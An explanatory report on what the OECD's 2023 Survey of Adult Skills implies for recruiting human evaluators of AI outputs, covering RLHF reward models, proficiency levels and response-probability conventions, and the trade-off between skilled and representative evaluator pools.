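# What adult skill surveys imply for recruiting people to evaluate and oversee AI

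## Human evaluators, human feedback and surveys of adult skills

Human evaluators judge whether an AI system's answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a reply could do harm. Developers use these judgements to train and check models. Both uses assume that evaluators can tell a good output from a bad one, and as outputs get harder to judge, this depends more on how well evaluators read, calculate and reason. International surveys have measured those abilities in the general population since the 1990s. The latest is the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, ran under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). People who staff evaluation work can use its data to estimate what share of adults has the skills a judging task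 needs, and to consider whether that share limits how far people can oversee AI.

### From one judgement to a training signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a jacket cost before a 20% discount if it now costs 80 euros. The model writes two answers, and an evaluator picks one. Answer A adds 20% of 80 to 80 and gives 96 euros. Answer B divides 80 by 0.8, because 80 euros is four fifths of the old price, and gives 100 euros. B is right, since 20% off 96 would be 76.80, but A reads smoothly and an evaluator in a hurry could well choose it.

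Judgements like this become human feedback when developers use them to train a model. Evaluators sometimes score single outputs, but more often they compare outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes interfaces that offer five or eight grades of preference between two outputs. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a simple choice between the two before training.

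One choice is little use by itself. Developers collect a great many, over many different questions, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output an evaluator would pick. The reward model gives each output a score. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two scores matters:

chance that an evaluator picks B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's score

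Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the evaluators' choices. If 70% of evaluators pick B in cases like the jacket, the best fit scores B about 0.85 higher than A. If only 40% do, A, the wrong answer, scores about 0.4 higher than B. (The percentages are invented, but the gaps follow from the formula.) Training never checks the price of the jacket. The reward model ends up predicting approval, so where most evaluators make the same mistake, it gives the wrong answer the higher score.

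The last step is reinforcement learning. The original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) modeled feedback collection as a function of the evaluator, the output and random noise. Careless slips are part of the noise and largely cancel over enough comparisons, but a misunderstanding that evaluators share does not. Casper and colleagues warned that evaluators' mistakes can be correlated in this way. They also listed the difficulty of judging hard outputs among the fundamental limits of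 RLHF, which no improved version of the method could fully remove. As part of their evidence, they cited a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Many comparisons have no right answer. Lambert contrasts choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with answering who is president of the United States. Even on factual questions, the chosen output only has to be better than the rejected one, and a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Skill data are much less useful for comparisons like the one between the poems than for judgements where one verdict is more correct than another.

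Human feedback is also a smaller part of training than it was when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats it as one component of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. AI models now also make many of the preference judgements. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

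Even so, human feedback is still in use. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of how AI agents might improve themselves, argues that sustained autonomy requires less reliance on human judgements, but still treats those judgements as the foundation of the feedback that agents receive. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision in fields without an automatic check are preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an answer). Lambert also points to work in which the best results came from sending the challenging items to people and most of the data to AI. If developers follow that approach, human evaluators will see fewer but harder items.

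### What evaluators do before and after release

Evaluators do three jobs, and a mistake has different consequences in each. One, described above, is labelling training data. A single wrong label among thousands barely changes a reward model, so a developer should worry most about errors that many evaluators share.

Evaluators also test models before release by grading answers to benchmark questions or by trying to provoke harmful outputs, a practice called red-teaming. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes that safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous text, also depend on human judgement. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right, matters most here because a flaw that testers approve goes out with the product. Outsiders often cannot tell how good the judgements were. The same paper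 cites a review which found that most methodology sections in major RLHF studies gave no statistics on how often evaluators agreed.

The remaining job is supervising a system in use, as when a translator corrects a machine translation or a programmer reads through code that a model has written. Few of these people would call themselves evaluators. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* presents the shift from producing such work to verifying it as one way AI could make tasks easier, since verifying is slightly simpler. That is probably true of many tasks, and Lambert also says that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the evaluator has to think of how to check. In the jacket example, that means taking 20% off each answer, which settles the matter in seconds.

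The spread of skill in the population also matters most directly for supervision. A developer who needs a few hundred evaluators can test thousands of applicants and keep the best, but an employer whose office staff have begun checking AI output has to rely on the people it already employs. Often only one person checks each output before somebody acts on it.

### The Survey of Adult Skills

Interviewers tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023 for the second cycle of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The sample represents 673 million people, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills*. It followed the International Adult Literacy Survey (IALS) of 1994–98, the Adult Literacy and Life Skills Survey (ALL) of 2003–07, and PIAAC's first cycle of 2011–18.

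The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes a survey that targeted residents aged 16 to 65 who did not live in institutions, whatever their nationality or language. An interviewer first asked about education, work and background, then handed over a tablet. Sixteen fairly easy questions sorted people by ability. For most of those who went on to the main test, software then chose literacy and numeracy items suited to their ability. Each person who reached the main test took two of its three domains.

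The survey had no time limit, so its results tend to overstate how well people would do as paid evaluators. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators are often paid by the item, which gives them a reason to cut corners. On the other hand, the survey had little consequence for the people who took it, and some may have tried less hard than they would at work. The size of either effect on judging AI output is unknown.

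The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines the three domains.

Literacy means "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" for a purpose, such as reaching a personal goal, learning something or taking part in society. The texts include web pages, tables and sets of documents by different authors. Evaluating a text here means judging whether it is accurate, credible, complete, consistent and relevant to the task.

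Numeracy is "accessing, using and reasoning critically with mathematical content, information and ideas" to handle the mathematical demands of adult life. The evaluating part of numeracy is very close to an evaluator's job, since it involves considering whether a solution to a practical problem is reasonable, then deciding whether to accept or revise it.

Adaptive problem solving is the ability to reach one's goals in a changing situation where no method of solution is immediately available. In one sample task, people use an interactive map to plan a drive that includes a school run and a stop for groceries, then replan when obstacles appear. The domain was new in 2023 and replaced a test of problem solving with digital technology, which 8% to 57% of people, depending on the country, had not taken because they lacked familiarity with computers.

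In the pool, 15 of the 80 literacy items and 19 of the 80 numeracy items test evaluating. One of the numeracy items resembles a small AI oversight exercise. Someone has used an online calculator to work out how many rolls of wallpaper a room needs, but has entered at least one wrong value. The test-taker has to find the error and enter the correct figure. Most items, though, test finding, understanding or calculating something, and the survey places each person on one scale per domain, which doesn't separate skill at catching errors from the other skills.

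General surveys of adult skills do not measure specialist knowledge. The OECD kept job-specific texts out of the literacy test because they depend on background knowledge, and none of the tasks requires such knowledge. A high score is therefore no evidence that someone can check a drug dose or a contract clause, which takes domain expertise.

The survey's coverage also has gaps. The share of selected people who took part ranged from 27% in Denmark to 73% in Korea, and was 28% in the United States. The OECD analysed the possible bias wherever the rate fell below 70%, which was in nearly every country. All the participating countries except Croatia and Singapore are OECD members. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of the evaluators in OpenAI's early work on RLHF were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Neither the Philippines nor Bangladesh took part in the 2023 survey, so it does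 not describe the populations those evaluators came from.

### Two literatures that have not met

Whether the share of skilled adults limits oversight depends on how many evaluators the work needs. If only 1% of adults had the necessary skill, for example, that would still be about 6.7 million of the 673 million people the OECD survey represents. That is plenty for any developer's testing team, but far too few if every office that used AI needed such a person to check its output.

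The matter is pressing in late 2026 because models now reason at length, call software tools and write code over many steps, so an evaluator may have to review a long record of actions instead of two paragraphs. In 2022, experts judged that AI could already answer around 80% of the survey's literacy questions, which the OECD describes as significantly more than most adults who took the test, and models have advanced a long way since.

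Answering this question requires combining research on human feedback with research on adult skills. Human feedback research records what evaluators decide and how often they agree, and Casper and colleagues could draw on reports of evaluators' nationality, age and ethnicity, but none of this information places evaluators on a general scale of skill. Research on adult skills has that scale and representative samples, but no AI outputs for people to judge. The OECD argues that a few dozen test items reveal an underlying proficiency, which allows fairly robust predictions of what a person can do across a wide range of other tasks. Judging AI output should be one of those tasks, but the OECD's argument is general. Testing it for this task would require giving the same people both the survey's test and a set of AI outputs with known correct verdicts.

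Two searches of the main preprint archive for computer science and one general web search, all made in late 2026, turned up no study that had done so. The search was thin and left out PubMed, the index of biomedical research, which might include such a study of clinicians or patients.

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether proficiency scores from the survey predict judging accuracy, the share of an evaluator's verdicts that match the correct answer, so for now that link is an inference. The closest studies use the survey for other purposes. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) turned 3,200 records from the survey's public files into synthetic personas, each played by a copy of the model GPT-5-mini, to simulate how adults with different skills would assess Canada's national AI strategy. The simulation included no human judgments. The OECD asked 11 computer experts which of the survey's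 questions AI could solve, which assesses AI's abilities rather than those of the people evaluating it.

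## How to read a proficiency level in the Survey of Adult Skills

The survey's proficiency levels are easy to misread. A person's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder, so a label such as "Level 4" does not separate people who can do a kind of task from people who cannot. The OECD had to choose how likely success must be before a task counts as matching a person's score. With a different choice, the same adults would look much more or much less able.

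### How adults are spread across the levels

The three scales run from 0 to 500 and use the same cut-offs between levels, except that adaptive problem solving stops at Level 4. The shares below, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, are averages across the participating OECD countries and economies.

| Level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
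|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Level 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Level 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| Level 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Level 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% (326 and above) |
| Level 5 | 376 and above | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |
| Mean score | | 260 | 263 | 251 |
| Standard deviation | | 55 | 58 | 47 |

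The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean. The survey's distributions are close to bell-shaped except at the very top. A bell curve with the literacy mean and standard deviation puts 11.5% of adults at 326 or above, and the survey found 11.7%. At Level 5, the curve gives 1.7% of adults in literacy, where the survey found 1.1%, and 2.6% in numeracy, where it found 1.7%. (The bell-curve percentages are calculated from the OECD's means and standard deviations and are not OECD estimates.) The curve therefore overestimates how many people exceed a very high score.

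The countries in these averages differ widely. In literacy, 35% of adults in Finland reach Level 4 or 5, compared with 2% in Chile and Lithuania. In numeracy, the share ranges from 31% in Finland to 2% in Chile. In adaptive problem solving, Finland again leads with 13% at Level 4, while six countries, including Italy and Korea, have fewer than 1%.

A country's mean score doesn't reliably show how many of its adults score at the top levels. Lithuania's literacy mean is 238 and Chile's is 218, yet the same share of adults reaches the top two levels in both countries, because Lithuanian scores cluster unusually closely around the mean. In the United States, the literacy mean of 258 is close to the OECD average, but scores are more spread out, with more than 160 points separating the top tenth of adults from the bottom tenth, compared with 140 on average. The United States should therefore have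 more very strong and very weak readers than its mean suggests.

### What people at the top levels are asked to do

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes test items from each level. In an item at the bottom of the literacy scale (difficulty 161), people read a very short text message from a bank and say how long a code remains valid.

Desk Cycling, at 362 on the literacy scale, is a Level 4 item. People read an article about small pedalling machines that fit under a desk, and a blog where four users describe using one. They then pick the statement that both a particular blogger and the study director in the article would agree with. Some wrong options fit only one of these two people, and others fit a different blogger. An evaluator who checks an AI summary against two documents has to do something similar, because a claim can be true of one source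 and false of the other.

In Electric Cars, a numeracy item at 348, one bar graph shows the purchase price of three cars and another shows what each costs to drive per kilometre. Respondents have to work out how long a driver would need to recoup the electric car's extra price over the diesel one. To use invented numbers, suppose the electric car costs 6,000 euros more and saves 5 cents a kilometre, and the driver covers 16,000 kilometres a year. She saves 800 euros a year, so the answer is seven years and six months. Each step is school arithmetic, but seeing which steps to take is hard because the graphs are in money and the answer has to be in years and months.

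Flying Hours is by far the hardest item in the survey, with a difficulty score of 496. People see average flying hours and average monthly pay per pilot at ten airlines, and choose which of four types of graph best displays the relationship between the two. They can tap each option to see the data drawn that way. Someone who has studied statistics would probably answer in seconds. Difficulty on this scale reflects how few people get an item right, so an item that takes little work can still score high if it requires an idea that few people have learned.

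The hardest adaptive problem solving items change while people work on them. In Ships Ahoy, which the OECD places at 350, people steer a simulated boat around islands to a harbour as the wind varies. They see the route only as they go.

The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives the difficulty of every item, and few are at Level 4 or above. By a count from that list, 8 of the 80 literacy items are at Level 4 and none is at Level 5. Of the 80 numeracy items, 14 are at Level 4 and 2 at Level 5. Adaptive problem solving has 12 of its 65 items at Level 4, and 5 of those belong to a single scenario about a power plant. The literacy items have a further weakness for work with AI, because only one of the eight at Level 4 tests evaluating, and its difficulty of 329 is barely inside the level. The other seven test understanding. A high literacy score is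 therefore good evidence that someone can follow a difficult text, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether the text is sound.

The OECD keeps Desk Cycling, Electric Cars and Flying Hours confidential so that it can reuse them, but readers can try other items, with the correct answers, on its *PIAAC released items* page.

### From answers to a score

Two people who take the survey seldom answer the same set of questions, so a count of right answers would not put them on one scale. Item response theory solves this by estimating a curve for each item, which gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of proficiency. In a simple version:

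chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − m)))

Here p is the person's proficiency, m is the score at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve for reward models, with the difference between two outputs' scores in place of p − m. Fuller versions add a minimum chance of success for items that people can guess.

Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* plots such curves for the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, a US survey whose descriptions of literacy levels carried over into later international ones. On an average task in prose literacy, the reading of continuous text, an adult scoring 205 had a 35% chance of success, rising to 50% at 225 and 80% at 269. The formula fits all three points if k is about 0.03. Some tasks separate strong from weak readers more sharply,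 but even on the sharpest of the survey's 165 tasks, the chance of success rose from almost zero to near certainty over about 100 points, or two whole levels.

Once statisticians have the curves, they can estimate a person's proficiency by finding the level that makes that person's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Failing an easy item therefore affects the estimate differently from failing a very hard one, and people who answered different items can still be placed on the same scale.

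### The 67% convention

The chance of solving an item rises gradually with a person's score, so there is no obvious score to use as the item's difficulty. The OECD uses the score at which a person has a 67% chance of solving the item, a percentage called the response probability. A person who scores 300 in literacy should therefore solve 67% of items with a difficulty of 300, 95% of items at 250 and 28% of items at 350.

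By design, someone at the very bottom of a level should solve about half of a set of items from that level, and someone in the middle about 67%. The adult surveys before PIAAC used 80% instead of 67%. According to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills*, PIAAC changed the figure to match PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

The change did not affect people's estimated proficiency, but it moved items down the scale. In an example from the first cycle of PIAAC, the OECD placed a literacy item about a "Summer Streets" event at 350 under the 67% convention and at 369 under the 80% convention. The cut-offs between levels stayed the same, so the description of a given level now covers harder tasks than it would have in the 1990s, and people at that level succeed at them less often. A recruiter who uses a description of "Level 3" from an older survey is asking for something different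 from Level 3 today.

### Being at a level and being reliable at it

The OECD also publishes the chance of success for people at particular scores on items from each level. These are the rows for the harder items:

| Domain and items | 250 | 275 | 300 | 325 | 350 | 375 | 400 | 425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 40% | 54% | 66% | 77% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Literacy, Level 4 | 7% | 14% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
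| Numeracy, Level 3 | 41% | 54% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 | 23% | 32% | 43% | 55% | 66% | 76% | 84% | 89% |
| Problem solving, Level 3 | 39% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Problem solving, Level 4 | 37% | 46% | 55% | 63% | 71% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

A person scoring 300 in literacy, the middle of Level 3, solves about 26% of Level 4 items, while a person scoring 350, the middle of Level 4, solves about 61%. Even the person at 350, who reads better than at least 88% of adults, fails nearly four in ten items at their own level.

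A person can be at a level, then, without reliably solving its items. If reliably means nine times in ten, Level 4 literacy items require a score of more than 400, which is well into Level 5. Even Level 3 items require about 375 in literacy or numeracy, a score that only one or two adults in a hundred reach. A job advertisement for people with "Level 3 literacy" will attract people who solve anywhere from just over half to about three-quarters of Level 3 items.

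The same level also means different things in different domains. People who score 300 solve 26% of Level 4 items in literacy, 43% in numeracy and 55% in adaptive problem solving. At a score of 350, the share is 35 percentage points higher in literacy but only 16 points higher in problem solving. A recruiter who selects for high scores should therefore expect a smaller gain on Level 4 items in problem solving than in literacy.

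These percentages describe how reliably people complete survey tasks of known difficulty, not how accurately they would judge AI outputs. Someone with no idea how to solve a typical survey item will usually get it wrong, whereas an evaluator who guesses which of two outputs is correct will be right half the time. Anyone recruiting evaluators still has to work out how a judging task compares with the survey tasks.

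### How the bar for "able" changes the count

Kolstad, who worked at the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), showed how much the results depend on the convention. The 1992 survey used 80% and reported that nearly half of American adults were in the bottom two of five literacy levels. Yet most of those adults had told interviewers that they read and wrote English well or very well. Critics suspected that the 80% convention explained part of the gap between the reported levels and the adults' own assessments.

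Kolstad tested how sensitive the results were by moving the boundaries between levels while keeping the same kinds of task in each. He related the difficulty of 71 prose tasks to four features: how closely the question matched the text, how tempting the wrong information was, how abstract the requested information was, and how hard the text was to read. He then used these relationships to calculate where each boundary would fall for other success rates, and counted the adults on either side.

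| Success rate that counts as able | Score needed for the top level | Adults at the top level | Adults at the bottom two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 408 | 1% | 65% |
| 80% (used in 1992) | 375 | 3% | 47% |
| 65% | 345 | 12% | 32% |
| 50% | 320 | 24% | 22% |

The rows describe the same people and differ only in the success rate required to count as able to do a task. Depending on that rate, either 1% or 24% of Americans could handle the hardest prose tasks. Lowering it from 80% to 65% moved the boundaries between levels by 23 to 30 points, more than thirty times the 0.7-point standard error of the national average. The choice of success rate therefore matters much more than sampling error when interpreting these surveys.

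The 1992 survey took its 80% bar from a test of American schoolchildren, whose designers wanted to be confident that pupils had mastered a task before reporting that they could do it. That test later moved to 65%, a figure its technical director called arbitrary but carefully chosen. There is a statistical case for a figure near two-thirds, because a correct answer to an open question is most informative about a person at that level. Kolstad objected that the best figure is closer to 50% if wrong answers count as well. A 50% bar also balances the error of describing people as able who then fail against the error of describing people as unable who would have succeeded.

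That balance suits describing a whole population better than it suits hiring. When evaluators approve drug information or financial advice, hiring someone who lacks the skill does far more harm than rejecting someone who has it, which is a reason to set a high threshold. A developer who collects several independent judgements on each item can accept a lower one.

Similar estimates can be made from the 2023 figures. To solve half of Level 4 literacy items, an adult needs a score of about 335, which about 9% of adults reach. Solving two-thirds takes about 360, which roughly 3% reach. Solving 80% takes about 380, which about 1% reach, and solving 90% takes about 410, which well under half a percent reach. These estimates are rough and are not the OECD's own. They assume that success rates change linearly between the published values and that scores follow a bell curve, adjusted downwards at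 the top to match the 1.1% of adults whom the survey found at Level 5.

### Limits of the scores

The estimates are weakest at the highest level, which matters most to a recruiter for difficult work. The survey had no literacy items above 372 because very hard reading tasks would have taken too much testing time. As a result, the OECD states that the test provides "no direct information" on what adults at Level 5 can do. The official description of Level 5 is a guess based on the hardest Level 4 items, worded with "may" and "presumably". It includes evaluating evidence-based arguments and the reliability of unfamiliar sources. A good evaluator of AI research reports would need similar skills, but the survey did not test them at that level.

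Scores also depend on the language of the test. The OECD gives the example of a British citizen in France who reads English very well but does badly on a test in French. In the United States, people could answer the background questions in Spanish, but the test itself was only in English. People who could not manage even the background interview filled in a short questionnaire in their own language, and statisticians estimated their skills from facts such as age, schooling and country of birth. According to the OECD, this group made up 5.3% of the population in Denmark and more than half of foreign-born adults in Czechia. Many of them may be excellent evaluators in another language. A high score on a test in Korean or Finnish does not show that someone can judge English outputs.

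Low response rates are harder to assess, because nobody knows how well the people who refused would have done. The OECD graded each country by how much caution its results require. Finland and Germany fell into the "low caution" group, Japan, Canada and the United States into "medium", and Italy and Latvia into "high". When analysts tried other ways of weighting the samples, national averages moved by four points at most. Shifting the bell curve of scores by four points changes the share of adults at literacy Level 4 or above by about 1.4 percentage points, which is roughly an eighth of that share.

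NCES's *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes* reports that Americans who responded at the first attempt scored 12 to 14 points below the overall average. When everyone who had responded by the fourth attempt was included, the average was within a point of the final one. Repeated attempts evidently helped, but they could not reveal the skills of people who never took part, which is a reason to read the results with care.

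The low stakes also limit what the scores can show, since American participants received $100 for completing the test, however well they did. The OECD looked for signs that people had not tried, such as very rapid answers, many blanks, or well-educated native-born adults failing the easy opening questions. It found enough of these signs in Poland to attach a warning to that country's results. Interviewers caused some of the problems there, and the OECD discarded the test answers from 559 interviews. Participants could use calculators and notepads, so the numeracy scores describe what adults can do with ordinary aids.

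The survey measures groups, not individuals. Each person answered too few questions for a precise personal score, and most people answered none in one domain. Statisticians filled the gaps with a model that combines a person's answers with their background. For each person in each domain, the model produced several "plausible values", which are scores drawn at random from the range that fits this information. Averaged over thousands of people, these values describe the population well. But one person's values partly reflect how other people with a similar education and job did.

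Kolstad noted that a typical adult in the 1992 survey answered 11 prose tasks, too few to measure any one person accurately. Using the item curve above, we can calculate the error for a score based on 11 of Kolstad's average tasks, all of ideal difficulty for the person, with no background information. The standard error is about 19 points, so the 95% range is about 75 points wide, or one and a half levels. Real tests would be less accurate because their items would be less well matched to the person. A recruiter who gave each applicant a dozen survey-style questions could separate very strong readers from weak ones, but could not confidently tell whether an applicant belonged at Level 3 or Level 4.

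## Which judgements need skilled evaluators and which need representative ones

A recruiter has to decide whether a task needs high scorers before deciding how high a score to require. The price of the jacket before its discount has a correct answer, and an evaluator with stronger numeracy is more likely to find it. But whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt depends on what people think of it. On that question, the opinion of someone who scores 350 in literacy counts no more than that of someone who scores 220, so a recruiter who hires only high scorers will miss the opinions of everyone else.

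A judgement is factual if its correct answer does not depend on who is judging. A value judgement expresses what somebody prefers or thinks ought to happen. If two careful evaluators disagree and more information would show that one of them has made a mistake, the judgement is factual. Many instructions mix the two kinds. To answer "Which reply is more helpful?", an evaluator has to judge whether the replies are correct and whether their length and tone suit the reader, and one click records both judgements together.

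### Three roles for an evaluator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely make clear why an evaluator's judgement should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

Evaluators may judge cases on the designers' behalf when the designers have no time to do so. They should then answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Evaluators may instead provide evidence, so that their verdicts give the designers a reason to change their minds. Or evaluators may have authority to decide because, as a group, they represent the public. The designers then have a reason to comply even when they think the group chose badly, much as a government complies with a vote it lost.

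Recruiters have to separate evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. The last column below is an inference from Coyne's argument.

| Role | Typical question | Whom to select | Does a skill threshold fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Which output best fits company policy? | People who reproduce the designers' verdicts | Only if the policy is hard to apply |
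| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with the relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not for a sample |
| Authority to decide | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random, representative group | No |

Some of these roles need separate groups of evaluators. If designers remove evaluators who disagree with them, as OpenAI partly did in 2022, the rest cannot claim to represent the public. Excluding people below a skill threshold causes the same problem, but it is easier to overlook because it looks like ordinary quality control.

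Even when a question has a factual answer, someone may need the authority to decide whether a model should give it. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne would have a representative group decide this, because whether the model should take a stance is a matter of policy, even though the winner is a matter of fact. Some factual questions also need evaluators with varied experiences, because people exposed to a harm may notice it when outsiders do not.

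### Whom a threshold would exclude

Skills differ between social groups, so requiring a minimum skill level changes the mix of people in the evaluator pool. According to the OECD, adults with at least one parent who has a university degree or similar qualification score an average of 50 points higher in literacy than adults whose parents did not finish upper secondary school. Foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents score an average of 44 points lower than native-born adults with native-born parents.

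The table converts group averages into the share of each group that would pass a threshold set at literacy Level 4 (326 points). These shares are calculations, not OECD estimates, based on the assumption that scores in every group follow a bell curve with the whole population's standard deviation of 55 points.

| Group | Mean literacy score | Estimated share at Level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| A parent with tertiary education | 284 | 22% |
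| A parent with upper secondary education, none with tertiary | 264 | 13% |
| No parent with upper secondary education | 234 | 5% |
| Native-born, native-born parents | 267 | 14% |
| Foreign-born, foreign-born parents | 222 | 3% |
| – speaks the host country's language at home | 243 | 7% |
| – speaks another language at home | 204 | 1% |

People with highly educated parents would pass at nearly five times the rate of people whose parents had little schooling. The estimates for immigrants are the least certain, because their scores may be more spread out than the calculation assumes.

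Part of the immigrant gap reflects the language of the test. Only 45% of foreign-born adults speak the host country's language at home. When the OECD adjusted for language spoken at home, age, gender, education and parents' education, the gap fell from 44 points to 28. Weak English is a handicap for someone checking a contract in English. But if the task is to judge whether a reply insults immigrants, the recruiter would do better to translate the reply than to reject an evaluator whose English is weak.

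Differences between men and women are smaller. Men average 10 points more in numeracy, or 12 after adjusting for education and background, while women average 3 points more in literacy. If equal numbers of men and women applied, requiring Level 4 numeracy would produce a pool of about 43% women, by the same kind of calculation. A literacy threshold would keep the pool nearly balanced.

### When evaluators contradict themselves

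Recruiting a representative group is useful only if its members' answers express views they actually hold. In the position paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that people's answers always do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, an evaluator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

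Ghafouri and colleagues tested how instability affects verdicts about harm using *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The dataset deliberately over-represents borderline requests. They split the evaluators at the median of a measure of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They also reported that, in simulated votes by groups of five, dropping inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

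It is unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. An appendix lists 17 flips when only consistent evaluators vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%, but the two counts together come close to 18.6%. The headline figure may therefore combine them, or it may refer to a smaller set of requests.

The result can support filtering out unstable answers. If those answers express no real opinion, keeping them dilutes everyone else's opinions, and in this dataset also makes the verdicts more lenient.

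It can equally serve as a warning, because of how the researchers measured inconsistency. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice. The measure compares ratings within a theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

Suppose one evaluator gives every privacy request 80 points, while another gives 5 to a question about protecting one's own data and 95 to a request for a stranger's home address. The first counts as perfectly consistent on privacy and the second as inconsistent, though the second has probably read more carefully. Li and colleagues designed their requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a good evaluator's ratings ought to vary within a theme. Filtering evaluators by this measure of consistency could remove careful people, or people with a lenient but sincere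 view, and make the system stricter without anyone deciding that it should be.

A fairer test is to repeat or reword an item. On three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, and careful reading is a less plausible explanation for those differences. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

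A skill threshold probably would not remove the inconsistent evaluators either, because education, a rough stand-in for skill, barely predicted inconsistency. But Li and colleagues found that more educated evaluators gave lower harm ratings. A developer could defend selecting for either education or consistency as a quality measure, but on the same data, selecting for education would make verdicts more lenient and selecting for consistency would make them stricter.

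### Arguments for skill and for representation

One argument for skilled evaluators is that value judgements depend on understanding. An evaluator who doesn't notice that a reply recommends a double dose may call it kind and clear. Skill also seems to matter for qualities that sound subjective. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts and found a median agreement of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowd workers also gave more generous ratings.

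That comparison treats the experts' verdicts as the standard, which is reasonable if the task is to apply a theory of empathic communication. Whether a patient feels understood is a different question, so *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used lay evaluators to capture the patient's perspective. But lay people are not necessarily representative, and the study used only two, both graduates with strong English.

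People need to understand an item to judge it, but requiring a high score on a general test is a crude way to ensure that they do. A recruiter can instead explain the relevant facts, translate the text, and ask a comprehension question about each item. Each question excludes only the people who misunderstood that item, whatever they would have scored on the general test.

The argument for representative evaluators starts from evidence that groups judge differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on replies to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings also did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's.

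Majority votes can hide such differences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation, argues that developers make this worse when they treat agreement as a sign of quality, because removing dissenters raises agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets on the quality of arguments. Researchers considered demographic balance when selecting evaluators for five of the datasets, and excluded people from three for disagreeing with other evaluators.

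However, demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) modelled 139,184 harm ratings by 4,075 evaluators and found that age, gender and cultural values accounted for about 1% of the variance. Li and colleagues used a longer list of traits, which accounted for about 2%. Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is full agreement.

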